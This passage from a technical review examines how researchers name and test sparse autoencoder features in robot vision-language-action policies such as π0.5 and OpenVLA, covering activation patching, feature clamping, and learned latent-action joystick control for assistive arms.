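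Grant and colleagues rank features by comparing whole tasks. For each category, such as "bowl", they calculate the standardised difference in a feature's strength between tasks that involve the category and tasks that don't. They then multiply this difference by how often the feature is among the most active. With this score they found features for 79 categories across five policies. But if most of the bowl tasks take place in the same scene, a feature that responds to the scene will score as well as one that responds to bowls.

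### A fixed rule and a test on new episodes

In their MIND system, Ahmed and colleagues list the categories before looking at any feature. Some categories describe the present state, such as "bowl grasped", and others describe the policy's next action, such as "gripper closes next". For a simulated robot, the simulator labels every frame. For a real robot, the labels come from the arm's joint positions, sensors in the hand and software that outlines the objects in the camera images.

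A feature *fires* when its strength exceeds a set fraction of the highest value it reached during training. The rule uses four fractions, 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, because a feature's weak activity is often less specific than its strong activity. For each category and fraction, the rule calculates precision (the share of firings where the category holds) and recall (the share of the category's frames where the feature fires).

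A category qualifies if precision is at least 0.9, recall is at least 0.05 and the feature fires at least 50 times. If several qualify, the feature gets the one with the highest recall.

Suppose a feature fires on 200 frames, and the three likeliest categories come out as follows.

| Category | Frames where it holds | Firings that fit | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper closes next | 940 | 188 | 0.94 | 0.20 |
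| Gripper near bowl | 2,450 | 196 | 0.98 | 0.08 |
| Arm moves down next | 3,000 | 150 | 0.75 | 0.05 |

"Arm moves down next" is not precise enough. The other two labels qualify, and the feature is named "gripper closes next" because that label has higher recall, although "gripper near bowl" is slightly more precise.

The rule is then applied to held-out episodes with the same name and firing level. The feature fires 150 times in these episodes, and the gripper closes next in 96 cases. Precision has fallen to 0.64, which is too low, so the name is dropped. Perhaps the feature responded to a view of the table that happened to come just before the gripper closed in the first set of episodes. Even if a name reaches the required precision, the feature's firings must again come from at least five episodes, with no more than half from any one of them.

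The second test is essential because, even with only 20 categories, 16,384 features and four firing levels give 1.3 million combinations, and some will fit by luck. For OpenVLA, the frames used to choose names also come from the same episodes as the frames used to train the autoencoder. The two sets alternate, so each frame is nearly identical to its neighbours, and testing whether a name holds more widely requires entirely new episodes.

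The low minimum for recall limits what an operator can infer from a feature's name. A feature named "bowl grasped" may be off in 95% of the frames where the robot is holding the bowl, so an inactive feature doesn't mean that the robot isn't holding it. Several features can share a name and together cover more cases. In π0.5, about 4,400 features have names from only 31 categories.

Few features pass the full test in OpenVLA. In each suite, 15 to 31 features kept a name for the next action when objects started in new positions, and 13 to 28 kept a name for a state. On a physical arm running π0.5, the backbone had 28 features with valid names for a pot-and-stove task and 12 for a cup-stacking task. Each task had only five held-out attempts, so each of these features had to fire in all five.

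| Method | Source of the categories | Check on the name | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching (Swann and colleagues) | A person's impression of the frames | Further episodes, judged by eye | No limit on wrong firings |
| Events (Jin and colleagues) | Changes in the arm's motion | Timing of the feature's activity | Describes events, not features |
| Fixed rule (Ahmed and colleagues) | A list written in advance | Precision and recall on held-out episodes | Finds only what is on the list |

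The fixed rule gives the best evidence that a name fits. But it could not have found the feature for bottles and plates coming into view, because nobody would have put that on the list. A developer could use the first two methods to find candidates, add them to the list and then apply the rule to episodes nobody has looked at. Any feature named this way could still have no effect on the robot's movement, and only clamping or a similar intervention can reveal whether it does.

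### Whether most features are memorised scenes

Swann and colleagues concluded that most of the features they found are *memorised*, meaning they respond to one episode, one scene or a narrow variant of a task. *General* features respond to the same thing across many episodes and tasks. A memorised feature can still be interpretable, for example if it is active whenever the robot is in a particular office, so the prevalence of memorised features doesn't conflict with the figure of 79%.

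They labelled 30 clear examples by hand for each dataset and trained a classifier to sort the rest. For LIBERO, the probability that a feature is general is

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-y}},\qquad y=-4.20+1.89\,o+1.80\,c+0.52\,a-0.36\,r$$

where $o$ is how many times the feature switches on per episode, $c$ the share of episodes in which it appears, $a$ its average strength and $r$ how long it stays on relative to the episode. The table gives the results for one layer of each policy. DROID is a collection of recordings from real arms in varied surroundings.

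| Policy and training data | Active features | General | Memorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO | 2,044 | 32 | 98.4% |
| π0.5, DROID | 2,046 | 104 | 94.9% |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 1,775 | 8 | 99.5% |

Swann and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier labels some general features as memorised. One feature is on at the start of 73% of LIBERO episodes, whatever the scene, and seems to represent the arm's resting position. It switches on once per episode, so $y=-4.20+1.89+1.32+0.02-0.05=-1.02$ and $P=0.27$, and the classifier labels it memorised. Even if the feature appeared in every episode, $P$ would only rise to 0.37. In DROID, a feature for grasping lids of any kind was also labelled memorised, because few episodes involve lids.

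Swann and colleagues put more weight on the comparison between datasets, where more varied training data goes with more general features. But the DROID and LIBERO classifiers have different coefficients. If the resting-position feature appeared in every episode, the DROID classifier would give it a probability of 0.77, compared with 0.37 from the LIBERO classifier. The difference between 98.4% and 94.9% could therefore come at least partly from using different classifiers.

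Evidence from within one dataset weakly supports the same conclusion. As π0.5 trained longer on DROID, its features appeared in a smaller share of episodes. Knowledge insulation, a training method meant to protect the backbone's general abilities, reversed this trend, but it raised the median probability of a feature being general only from between 0.179 and 0.190 to 0.206.

Ahmed and colleagues argue that the high share of memorised features results from averaging the tokens and naming features by hand. When they kept the tokens separate and named features by their fixed rule, they found features whose names still applied in new episodes. For OpenVLA, these included episodes of a task that the autoencoder had not been trained on.

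However, they didn't test averaging on its own. Their study of OpenVLA also differs from Swann and colleagues' in the layer, the type of autoencoder, the number of features (16,384 instead of about 2,000) and the recordings. They recorded the policy's own attempts instead of training demonstrations. Any of these differences could have contributed. Swann and colleagues tried keeping the instruction's tokens separate, though they still averaged each camera image. The features became harder to interpret, and fewer than ten per layer looked general.

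The two teams' counts are also closer than one would expect from the argument. At most 59 of Ahmed and colleagues' 16,384 OpenVLA features (0.4%) kept their names in a given suite, and Swann and colleagues classed 0.5% of theirs as general. The 0.4% figure probably undercounts general features, because it leaves out those that match nothing on the list, but it is little evidence that general features are common. For π0.5, Ahmed and colleagues used one task per suite and moved the objects around, so the names that held were tested across layouts but not across tasks.

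The same feature can fit both descriptions. Suppose a feature fires once, just before the gripper closes, in 30% of LIBERO episodes from many tasks, and almost never at other times. It could easily pass the fixed rule, which accepts a recall of 0.05, while Swann and colleagues' classifier would give it about a 0.15 probability of being general. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) uses the same four measurements but divides general features into those that reflect the current situation and those that predict what comes next. That distinction would help an operator more than the single label "general".

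The safest reading is that the 90-odd per cent figures overstate memorisation by an unknown amount, and that nobody has yet shown that most features are general. Researchers could settle much of the dispute by fitting both kinds of autoencoder to the same layer and recordings, then applying both tests to each.

### What the names should be compared with

Passing a naming test means little if arbitrary quantities pass it too. Ahmed and colleagues therefore applied their rule to single coordinates of the activation, to random directions and to features paired with shuffled labels. In OpenVLA, none of these kept any names, and neither did individual neurons or an autoencoder fitted to an untrained copy of the model. This last result counters the concern that an autoencoder might produce plausible features from any network.

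The other policies gave less clear-cut results. The table shows how many categories had at least one feature with a valid name.

| | LingBot-VLA, lifting a pot | LingBot-VLA, pressing a bell | π0.5, four LIBERO tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder features | 37 and 39 | 16 and 23 | 42–53 |
| Single coordinates | 29 and 22 | 12 and 14 | 13–16 |
| Random directions | 14 | 12 | 8–11 |

(For LingBot-VLA, the two numbers in the first row come from two training runs of the autoencoder, and those in the second from counting a coordinate when it rises or when it falls. There were 74 categories.)

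Random directions can pass the rule for naming features because some categories dominate an activation. In π0.5's action expert on the physical robot, a single direction held 34% of the variance and tracked the hand command almost perfectly. Most random directions overlap with it a little, so they track the hand command too. On the stove task, 3,231 random directions passed the rule for categories that hold at every movement token at once, such as an open hand, compared with 61 autoencoder features. Ahmed and colleagues therefore count these categories separately. Reporting a feature for "hand open" shows very little without a comparison to random directions.

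The autoencoder's lead on the bell task is small, and it had four times as many features as there were coordinates, which gave it more chances to match a category. It did worse than single coordinates in one setting, the first step of the process in which the action expert refines random noise into a movement. At that step, single coordinates matched four categories on each of the physical robot's tasks, while the autoencoder's features matched none.

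An untrained network is also a useful comparison for *linear probes*, simple classifiers that researchers train with labels to read a category from an activation. Ahmed and colleagues scored each probe by how often it ranked a frame where the category holds above one where it doesn't, so 0.5 is chance. On the stove task, a probe on the trained backbone scored 0.998. A probe on an untrained backbone scored 0.87, because the camera images and joint readings still passed through it. Reading "pot grasped" from an activation therefore doesn't show that the policy learned to represent it.

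### Whether the same features come back

Changing the random seed can also change which features an autoencoder finds in the same activations. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports this in language models. In one case, only 30% of about 131,000 features recurred with a different seed. Autoencoders that keep a fixed number of features active were less stable than those with a sparsity penalty.

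The results for robots fit this pattern. Jin and colleagues, who keep a fixed number of features, compared the five highest-ranked features from different runs and found that zero to two of them matched. The overall rankings still had correlations of about 0.9. One run may represent with a single feature what another spreads over several, so the top five can change while the overall ranking stays similar. Summary measures hardly changed. In OpenVLA, the variance explained ranged from 99.50% to 99.51% over three runs, so a stable score does not show that the individual features are stable.

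Ahmed and colleagues, who use a penalty, found that 81 to 83% of OpenVLA's named features recurred in a second run and that 73% of these had the same name, so roughly six in ten recurred with the same name. On the physical robot, 86 to 100% of the features with valid names recurred, and 84 to 91% of those kept their name. These figures are better than Paulo and Belrose's, but they count only features that already had a name, which are likely to be the clearest ones. Swann and colleagues, who keep a fixed number of features, trained seven autoencoders and report that the most active features in one episode looked similar each time, but those are also the features most likely to recur.

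With little extra work, a developer can train the autoencoder a second time and keep only the names that turn up in both runs. But all of these comparisons retrain the autoencoder on the same policy, so they don't show what happens to the names when the developer retrains the policy itself, from a new seed or on new demonstrations. Until someone tests this, the developer can rely on a list of names only for the autoencoder and policy version it came from, and has to repeat the naming after every update.

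## Testing whether the robot acts on what the name says

A feature's name can pass every check on recorded episodes and still be wrong. Suppose a robot learned to pick up a cup that always stood at the left edge of a table. One of its features fires in 200 frames, and in 190 of them the gripper is near both the cup and the left edge, so the names "gripper near the cup" and "gripper near the left edge" each have a precision of 0.95. Held-out episodes can't show which name is right if the cup stands in its usual place, because both names fit the same frames. Thrun's dark patch of wall raised the same doubt about whether a network responded to a thing or to its location.

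Moving the cup separates the two names.

| Where the gripper is | A feature for the cup | A feature for the place |
|---|---|---|
| At the cup, in its usual place | On | On |
| At the cup, 12 cm from its usual place | On | Off |
| At the usual place, with a box there | Off | On |
| At the usual place, with nothing there | Off | On |

Training contained only the first row. The other rows have to come from new episodes that somebody sets up for the purpose.

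In simulated tests of π0.5, Ahmed and colleagues moved every loose object by up to 12 or 13 centimetres and turned it by up to 45 degrees. One feature was named for the basket, and 92% of the camera image patches it fired on showed the basket. Patch position alone predicted the basket with a precision of only 9%. So at least some features follow an object around the image, but this doesn't yet show that the robot's arm follows the object too.

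### Replacing one task's activations with another's

Grant and colleagues tested this by examining how the arm moved. They ran a policy on one task and recorded its activations. Then they gave the policy a different scene and instruction, and at every step replaced its activations with the recorded ones. They reasoned that if the recording represented something like "pick up the bowl", the policy should be able to apply it to the new scene, but if it represented a path, the arm should repeat the old movement.

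In π0.5, they overwrote the last two of the action expert's 18 layers, at all 50 tokens for the coming movement. To score a run, they compared the direction of the robot's commands with the direction of its commands on each task without overwriting. A run counted as following the first task if its commands were more similar to that task's. They excluded near-ties. By this measure, π0.5 followed the first task in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. The table gives the results for all five policies.

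| Policy | Followed the first task, near-ties left out | Near-ties included | Completed the second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| X-VLA | 99.8% | 52.8% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4% | 77.9% | 5.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| SmolVLA | 52.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |

Outside π0.5, the results depend heavily on how they are calculated. The middle column uses the velocity of the robot's hand for X-VLA and GR00T N1.5, and X-VLA's figure falls to 39.5% when calculated from the commands instead. SmolVLA's 52.1% is the average of 78.6% when the researchers overwrote the action expert and 25.6% when they overwrote the vision-language part. All five policies nearly always failed the second task, but a policy can fail that task without repeating the first one.

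The measure is also lenient. When Grant and colleagues shuffled the recorded steps into a random order, 87% of π0.5's episodes in one test still counted as following the first task. Comparing the shapes of whole paths is stricter. By that comparison, 91% of episodes in the Goal suite were closer to the first task's path, but only 46% of the 24 episodes with long tasks were.

The experiment was repeated on a physical arm, a UR10e, after π0.5 was trained on 335 teleoperated episodes of seven tabletop tasks. When the instruction was to put a soft toy in a bowl but the model was given activations recorded during block stacking, the arm stacked blocks in all 26 runs. When the instruction and the recorded activations were swapped, it carried the toy to the bowl in 18 of 26 runs. In the other eight, it reached for the toy but failed to grasp it. Without the recorded activations, the arm never did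 the wrong task. With random activations of the same size, it did so once in 48 runs.

Next they moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its recorded position. In all 50 runs, the arm went to the old position, closed its hand on empty air, or on the wrong block if one was there, and then carried out the rest of the movement. When two blocks had swapped places, it stacked them smoothly in the wrong order.

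### What the replaced activations show

Grant and colleagues conclude that these policies learn *coordinate-bound motor programs*, paths tied to fixed positions in the workspace, but their experiment supports a narrower claim. π0.5 computes a movement by starting from random noise and refining it in several steps, each of which depends on the output of the action expert's last layer. Replacing that output with a recording prevents camera input from affecting the refinement. When the researchers also reused the starting noise, π0.5 reproduced the recorded movement exactly. This is very close to playing back a list of motor commands, and a robot doing that will miss the block if someone has moved it.

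The 50 runs therefore show that activations this close to the output specify a path, but not that π0.5 normally ignores where things are. Without the recorded activations, the same policy reached for the block in its new position.

A test at partial strength is more informative, because the cameras still have some influence. When the researchers mixed recorded and live activations in equal parts, 34 of 35 simulated episodes followed the first task. With a quarter of the recorded activation, only 4 of 35 did, although success at the second task had already dropped from 97% to 54%. (The mixing happens in two successive layers, so the recording ends up with more than its nominal share.)

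π0.5 fails more often when objects are moved, which is separate evidence that it relies on positions. Grant and colleagues cite a benchmark that moves objects, on which its success rate fell from 92–98% to 8–38%. They also found that it failed on all 25 starting layouts in one consecutive range, but succeeded on 23 and 20 out of 25 in the neighbouring ranges.

The layer therefore matters when naming a feature. A feature from late in the action expert might be active whenever the arm heads for the red block, and somebody might reasonably name it "red block". If the feature is actually part of a path, clamping it will send the arm to the block's old position even after the block has moved. A test that leaves the block in place will therefore appear to confirm the name.

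Grant and colleagues point out that the path could be tied to the rest of the scene instead of to fixed coordinates. Shifting the whole scene would show which, but they did not try it. Even that test might show little with activations from the last layer, because π0.5's commands in simulation are small displacements and would trace the same path from the same starting pose.

### Names for tasks and instructions

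Features that seem to represent the robot's task raise a similar problem, because the task is often clear from the scene alone. Grant and colleagues tested this by leaving out the instruction. The table gives success rates in simulation.

| LIBERO suite | π0.5, correct instruction | π0.5, none | OpenVLA-OFT, correct instruction | OpenVLA-OFT, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 91.0% | 31.6% | 100.0% | 96.0% |
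| Spatial | 91.0% | 55.0% | 92.0% | 58.0% |
| Goal | 92.6% | 5.8% | 98.0% | 12.0% |

In the Object suite, OpenVLA-OFT does almost as well without the instruction as with it. In the Goal suite, all ten tasks share one scene, so the images don't show which task is meant, and both policies do badly without an instruction. SmolVLA's success rate in the Object suite, unlike OpenVLA-OFT's, drops from 89.2% to zero without an instruction.

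A probe on the late layers of each policy could nevertheless identify the kind of prompt the policy had received with over 99% accuracy. A feature named "told to pick up the soup" could therefore pass any test on recordings even if the policy would have picked up the soup regardless of the prompt.

Other results suggest that π0.5 uses only part of an instruction. When told *not* to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 episodes. When the researchers changed the object's name in the instruction, the hand's final position did not differ significantly in any of three suites. They conclude that π0.5 needs an object's name to get started but doesn't use it to decide where to go. This conclusion seems too strong if applied to whole instructions, because π0.5 completes 92.6% of the Goal tasks, and only the instructions distinguish those tasks from one another. Negated or altered instructions are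 also unlike those it was trained on, so its failures with them may be weak evidence of how it treats ordinary ones.

The best evidence that something inside π0.5 represents the task comes from an edit early in the vision-language backbone. Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction with meaningless filler words of the same length, and the policy completed only 12 of 150 Goal episodes. They then added a single direction, calculated from the difference between the real instruction and the filler, to the activations of the third or sixth layer. With the edit at the better layer, the policy completed 113 of 150 episodes. It completed 6 with a random direction of the same size and 2 with the direction for a different task. The cameras still guide the movement after an edit this early, so the direction can't simply be replaying a recorded path. But the researchers calculated each direction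 in the scene where they tested it and did not test whether it could override a conflicting instruction.

### How to clamp a single feature

Replacing a whole activation changes everything the layer represents. To test one name, a researcher changes one feature and leaves the rest of the activation alone. Let $x$ be the activation, $u_i$ the feature's direction and $\alpha_i$ its present strength. To clamp the feature at the value $c$, the researcher adds only the difference:

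$$x'=x+(c-\alpha_i)\,u_i$$

Like residual write-back, this keeps the part of the activation that the sparse autoencoder can't reconstruct. Jin and colleagues use the same idea but multiply the feature's strength by $k$, so they add $(k-1)\,\alpha_i u_i$ to the activation.

Suppose a feature has a strength of 0.4. Clamping it at 3, above its training maximum of 2, adds 2.6 units of its direction. Multiplying it by 1.5 adds only 0.2, and would add nothing if the feature were off. Researchers can therefore clamp a feature to see what it does when it is on, or multiply it by zero to see what happens without it.

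The test needs a measurable prediction, written down in advance. For the feature named "arm moves down next", Ahmed and colleagues count the share of steps with a downward command. They run the policy from the same starting scene with and without clamping the feature at 1.5 times the highest strength it reached in training.

The test needs controls because any large enough change to a robot's activations will disturb its behavior. Ahmed and colleagues use two kinds: other active features clamped at the same multiple of their own maximum, and a random direction of equal length. If these controls move the arm down as often as the named feature does, the result is not evidence for the name. The researchers also clamp a direction fitted to the category's labels, which indicates how strong an effect one could hope for.

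### Twelve names that worked and a reversed one

Ahmed and colleagues ran 14 such tests on OpenVLA, using a task that had not been used to find or name the features. In 12 of them, the share of steps in the named direction rose from at most 0.25 to at least 0.92, and none of the controls raised it by more than 0.08. The table shows a selection of these tests, and its last row gives one result from π0.5.

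| Policy, suite and name | No clamp | Named feature clamped | Other features clamped | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial, "move along +x" | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| OpenVLA, Goal, "move up" | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| OpenVLA, Goal, "turn" | 0.14 | 0.92 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| OpenVLA, Spatial, "move down" | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| OpenVLA, Object, "move down" | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
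| π0.5, "move along +x" | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.48 | – |

This is strong evidence, though for a small set of names. The 14 tests cover seven movements across three suites, and each used only six to eight starting scenes. For some movements, no feature had a name that still fit on new episodes, so the researchers clamped the best-fitting one. They didn't clamp features for states, such as "bowl grasped", where it is harder to say what the arm should do.

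Both weak results concern moving down. When the researchers clamped all the features with that name together, the share rose to 1.00 in both suites, which suggests that OpenVLA spreads this movement over several features. But combining features lowered the share for moving along −x in the Spatial suite, where one feature reached 0.99 on its own and the combined direction reached only 0.20.

On π0.5, clamping the feature for moving along +x made the arm move in the opposite direction. The feature had passed the naming test, because the policy nearly always moved along +x when the feature was on. Ahmed and colleagues checked nine such features by calculating which changes to the activation would increase the named movement, and all nine pointed somewhat the wrong way. Directions fitted with labels did too, so the sparse autoencoder is not the cause.

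An internal quantity can predict a movement perfectly and still lower it when raised. Suppose a movement $a$ depends on two internal quantities, $a=2p-q$, and $q$ equals $p$ in every recording. Then $a$ equals $q$ in every recording, so $q$ predicts the movement perfectly. But raising $q$ by 1 while leaving $p$ alone lowers $a$ by 1. A network might contain something like $q$ to hold back a movement that is already under way, though nobody has shown that π0.5 works like this.

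Ahmed and colleagues argue that the name still identifies a quantity through which the policy acts. That is fair if the name is used only to read what the robot is doing, because an operator who sees "move along +x" activate can expect the arm to go that way. But anyone steering with the feature needs to know that its effect is reversed. Of the 20 features whose directions best matched a push along +x, 14 had the label "move along −x", but their precision was only 0.04 to 0.37, too low for the label to count as a name. Clamping one of them raised the share of steps along +x from 0.36 to 1.00.

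### Speed and height

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, took names from the policy's vocabulary instead of from its behaviour. A VLA contains feed-forward layers, whose output is a sum of fixed vectors:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x)=\sum_i f_i(x)\,w_i$$

The input determines how active each neuron is, $f_i(x)$, but the vector $w_i$ that the neuron contributes is fixed. The researchers converted each vector into a ranking of the words and other tokens in the model's vocabulary. They picked groups of neurons whose top-ranked words related to "slow", "fast", "low" or "high", and held each group's activations at a fixed value. This requires no training or robot data, which is an advantage over sparse autoencoders.

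In simulation with OpenVLA, clamping the "fast" groups moved the hand 28% further on average than clamping the "slow" groups. Häon and colleagues also ran a test on a physical arm, using a version of π0 trained on 75 episodes of carrying a toy penguin to a basket at various heights and 120 episodes of carrying a toy seal to a plate at various speeds. The instructions never mentioned height or speed. With ten runs per condition, clamping the "low" group produced the lowest paths, and clamping the "slow" group produced the slowest movements. Clamping random neurons made little difference, and adding a word such as "low" to the instruction had less effect than clamping the group.

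Clamping the "high" and "fast" groups, however, produced much the same movements as no clamp. Häon and colleagues suggest that the policy's normal movement may already count as high and fast. The two names may instead be wrong, and the experiment can't distinguish these explanations. To compare all conditions in identical situations, the researchers calculated the clamped movements but had the robot carry out only the normal ones. The speed result therefore shows that the policy would have chosen shorter steps, but not that the robot would complete the job slowly. The researchers also warn that the same group of neurons might mean "slow and careful" in one case and "slow and stuck" in another.

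The method worked less well for objects. Jin and colleagues tried it with neurons for "red" and "yellow" on an arm that was told to approach some chips. Over ten runs per condition, the arm did not consistently move toward the colour whose neurons were clamped, and the results overlapped with those for random vectors. Naming the colour in the instruction worked better than clamping.

### Switching features off

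Jin and colleagues tested features mainly by setting them to zero, one at a time, and counting how many tasks the robot completed. They compared features whose activity changes at events in the arm's motion, features that are highly active around those events, and randomly chosen ones.

| Where the feature is | Unmodified | Changes at events | Highly active near events | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
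| OpenVLA, last layer | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.8% | 68.7% |
| π0.5 backbone, four layers | about 97% | 94–96% | 95–97% | 96% |
| π0.5 action expert, four layers | 96.4% | 0–15% | 0–0.2% | 73–96% |

Features that change at events matter most in OpenVLA, while almost any high-ranking feature is indispensable in the action expert. Part of the reason could be that zeroing a strong feature changes the activation more than zeroing a weak one.

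If success drops when a feature is removed, the robot needs that feature, but the drop doesn't show what the feature represents. Removing either a "grasp" feature or one that keeps the arm steady would ruin the task. Jin and colleagues also chose features using one task and zeroed them during another, and success fell by almost as much. These features are probably involved in movements that many tasks share.

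Success rates can also miss an effect. The same researchers multiplied features in π0.5's action expert by 1.5 and found two that made the robot lift a bowl 6 to 7 centimetres higher, though it still completed every task. One of the two came from the random sample, so they had not chosen it for any activity related to lifting.

### When a test fails

A robot may use a feature even if clamping or zeroing it has no effect. In the π0.5 backbone, removing any one feature made almost no difference, but when Jin and colleagues removed 16 randomly chosen features from the first layer at once, success in the Goal suite dropped from 98% to 8%. Many features seem to carry overlapping information, so the policy can work without any one of them.

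Removing 16 features from layer 16 of the backbone had no clear effect either, probably for a different reason. The action expert reads from every layer of the backbone, and a change this late affects only the few layers that remain. The lack of a clear effect therefore reflects where the researchers intervened more than the features themselves.

A failed test is worth repeating with several features that share the name, at another layer, or at a different strength. A direction fitted with labels is a useful check. If that direction moves the arm as predicted and the named feature doesn't, that is evidence against the name. If neither does, the test may be unable to detect an effect at that layer. If the named feature moves the arm opposite to the prediction, it does have a causal role, so it is worth recording the direction of the effect and checking again whether the controls moved the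 arm the same way.

### Strong clamps on real robots

Most of these tests took place in simulation, which is safer. Jin and colleagues found that when they edited the action expert, success fell from nearly normal to nearly zero within a narrow range of edit strengths, so an edit that is slightly too strong can make the arm unstable. On their physical robot, they limited the range of strengths to protect the machine and people nearby. They regard safe limits for such edits as an unsolved problem.

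A clamp that works as intended can be dangerous too. In OpenVLA, it moved the simulated arm up to 22 centimetres within 20 steps, regardless of obstacles. The physical arm used by Ahmed and colleagues takes 20 steps a second, so the same movement would take no more than a second. The clamp that drove π0.5 along +x also reduced its success at the task from 100% to zero. If the sign is reversed, a clamp meant to move the arm away from a person could bring it closer. Ahmed and colleagues have not yet tried clamping on their physical robot. Anyone who does should start from the weakest setting, with nobody in reach and with limits on speed and force that the policy can't override.

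### Predicting what happens in a changed scene

Even if clamping a feature sends the arm to the cup, the feature could represent either the cup or the place where it usually stands. When the cup is in its usual place, both kinds of feature would send the arm there. Telling them apart requires a test in which the two names predict different movements, such as one where the cup has been moved.

A researcher could move the cup 12 centimetres from its usual place, put a box in its old place, and write down a prediction of where the arm will go when the feature is clamped. The arm should go to the cup's new position if "cup" is the right name for the feature, and to the box if "left edge" is. Testing several new positions is better than testing one, since the arm might reach a single position by luck. The researcher should record where the hand goes and not only whether it picks something up,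 because Grant and colleagues found that moving an object by about a centimetre was enough to spoil the grasp when recorded activations controlled the arm.

This test is harder for a feature to pass than fitting recordings or pushing the arm along an axis. The feature has to keep its meaning in scenes unlike those used to name it, and the rest of the policy has to turn it into the right movement. Most names that have passed a clamping test, such as "move up" or "slow", don't refer to objects, so moving the objects would hardly test them.

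Some work on real arms comes closer to testing this. Grant and colleagues report that Swann and colleagues used features of π0.5 to influence which object an arm chose when it had no instruction. Jin and colleagues told an arm whether to approach red or yellow chips, and varied the chips' positions so that it could not succeed by repeating one path. When they suppressed certain features in the action expert's last layer, the arm ended up further from the colour in the instruction. But they could not reliably choose which colour it went to, and a feature that deserves the name "red" should let them do that.

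## Giving an operator control through learned features

Researchers clamp a learned feature to test its name. With latent actions, an operator sets learned features moment by moment through a joystick.

### More joints than axes

The assistive arms in the studies below have seven joints, but the joystick has two axes, so conventional controllers use modes. In one mode the joystick moves the hand horizontally, in another it raises and turns the hand, and in a third it tilts the hand. *Learning Latent Actions to Control Assistive Robots* (Losey, Jeon and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of someone eating tofu with a fork. Even if nothing goes wrong, the person has to switch modes four times after positioning the fork: to angle it for cutting, to push it down, to bring it upright, and to stab the piece.

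Richer input devices avoid the problem for people who can use them. In *RynnWorld-Latent* (2026), an operator wears five motion trackers and a pair of sensor gloves to control two arms and two hands with a total of 54 degrees of freedom. Many people who need an assistive arm can't make the movements these devices track, so they use a joystick, a tube they sip or blow through, or a brain-computer interface.

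### Learning two controls from demonstrations

In *Controlling Assistive Robots with Learned Latent Actions*, Losey, Srinivasan and colleagues let the robot learn what the two axes should do. A caregiver first moves the arm by hand through everyday tasks, such as reaching for a shelf, pouring and stirring. At each moment, the robot records its state $s$ (mainly its joint angles) and its action $a$ (the joint velocities). In the studies below, 20 minutes or less of demonstrations was enough.

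A network called an encoder then compresses each pair of state and action into a latent action $z$, which has as many numbers as the joystick has axes. A second network, the decoder $\phi$, rebuilds the action from $z$ and the state. Training minimises

$$\mathcal L=\|a-\phi(z,s)\|^2+\lambda\,D_{KL}\big(\mathcal N(\mu,\sigma)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,1)\big)$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and spread that the encoder gives for $z$. The first term penalises errors in the movement. The second keeps the values of $z$ close to a standard normal distribution, which discourages the decoder from reacting violently to a slight push. This is a *conditional variational autoencoder*, and without the second term it is a plain conditional autoencoder. After training, the developers discard the encoder, and the joystick's position takes the place of $z$.

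"Conditional" refers to the decoder's use of the state. In one simulation, an arm with five joints had to move its hand back and forth along a wavy line, using a single control. One number can't specify five joint velocities on its own, but at any given point on the line the hand only has to go forwards or backwards, so one number is enough if the decoder also has the state. Conditional autoencoders had 1.4% of the error of a simple linear compression without the second term, and 3.7% with it. Autoencoders that ignored the state had at least about 98% of that error.

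Losey, Srinivasan and colleagues define three properties that such controls should have. Let $\mathcal T(s,a)$ be the state that follows when the robot performs action $a$ in state $s$. *Controllability* means that for any two states $s_i$ and $s_j$ in the demonstrations, some sequence of joystick inputs takes the robot from one to the other:

$$s_0=s_i,\qquad s_k=\mathcal T\big(s_{k-1},\phi(z_{k-1},s_{k-1})\big),\qquad s_K=s_j$$

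*Consistency* means that the same input has similar effects in nearby states. For some positive $\epsilon$ and $\delta$,

$$d\Big(\mathcal T\big(s_1,\phi(z,s_1)\big),\,\mathcal T\big(s_2,\phi(z,s_2)\big)\Big)<\epsilon\quad\text{whenever }\|s_1-s_2\|<\delta$$

where $d$ measures whatever matters in the task, such as the angle of a cup. *Scaling* means that larger inputs produce larger movements, or formally that $\|\mathcal T(s,\phi(z,s))-s\|\to\infty$ as $\|z\|\to\infty$. (A real joystick reaches its end stop long before that.)

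A control can respond predictably and still not take the hand where it needs to go. On the wavy line, the conditional models ended up 5.6% and 11.1% as far from their targets as the linear compression did. But the linear compression did best on the joint test of consistency and scaling, which measured how closely the hand's movement followed a straight-line function of the input. Its $R^2$ was 0.99, compared with 0.94 and 0.95 for the conditional models.

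### When the axes do not do what the user expects

The training objective does not determine whether pushing the joystick to the right moves the hand to the right, so this is partly a matter of chance. If the encoder reversed the sign of the first number and the decoder reversed it back, every rebuilt movement would be the same, and so would the loss. The same kind of freedom allowed a model to describe boxes by rotated features.

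Suppose an operator wants to use a robot to fetch a cup and pour its contents into a bowl. The joystick gives two inputs, $u_1$ from −1 (left) to 1 (right) and $u_2$ from −1 (back) to 1 (forward). The robot has learned the following controls.

| Situation | $z_1=1$ | $z_2=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching for the cup | Hand moves left at 10 cm/s | Hand moves forward at 10 cm/s |
| Holding the cup over the bowl | Cup tilts right at 20°/s | Cup rises at 5 cm/s |

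The operator expects a push to the right to move the hand right, and later to tilt the cup right. If the joystick's values $u$ go straight to the decoder as its input $z$, pouring works but the hand moves the wrong way during the reach. Reversing the first axis corrects the reach, but then the cup tilts left and the water misses the bowl. The correction therefore has to depend on the state, with $z_1=-u_1$ before the grasp and $z_1=u_1$ after it.

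The change from moving to tilting is useful because the task needs more movements than two axes can provide at once. Losey, Jeon and colleagues add this dependence on the situation as a fourth requirement. But the operator has to know when the change happens, and people differ in what they expect. With the fork above the tofu, one person may push down to cut and another to stab.

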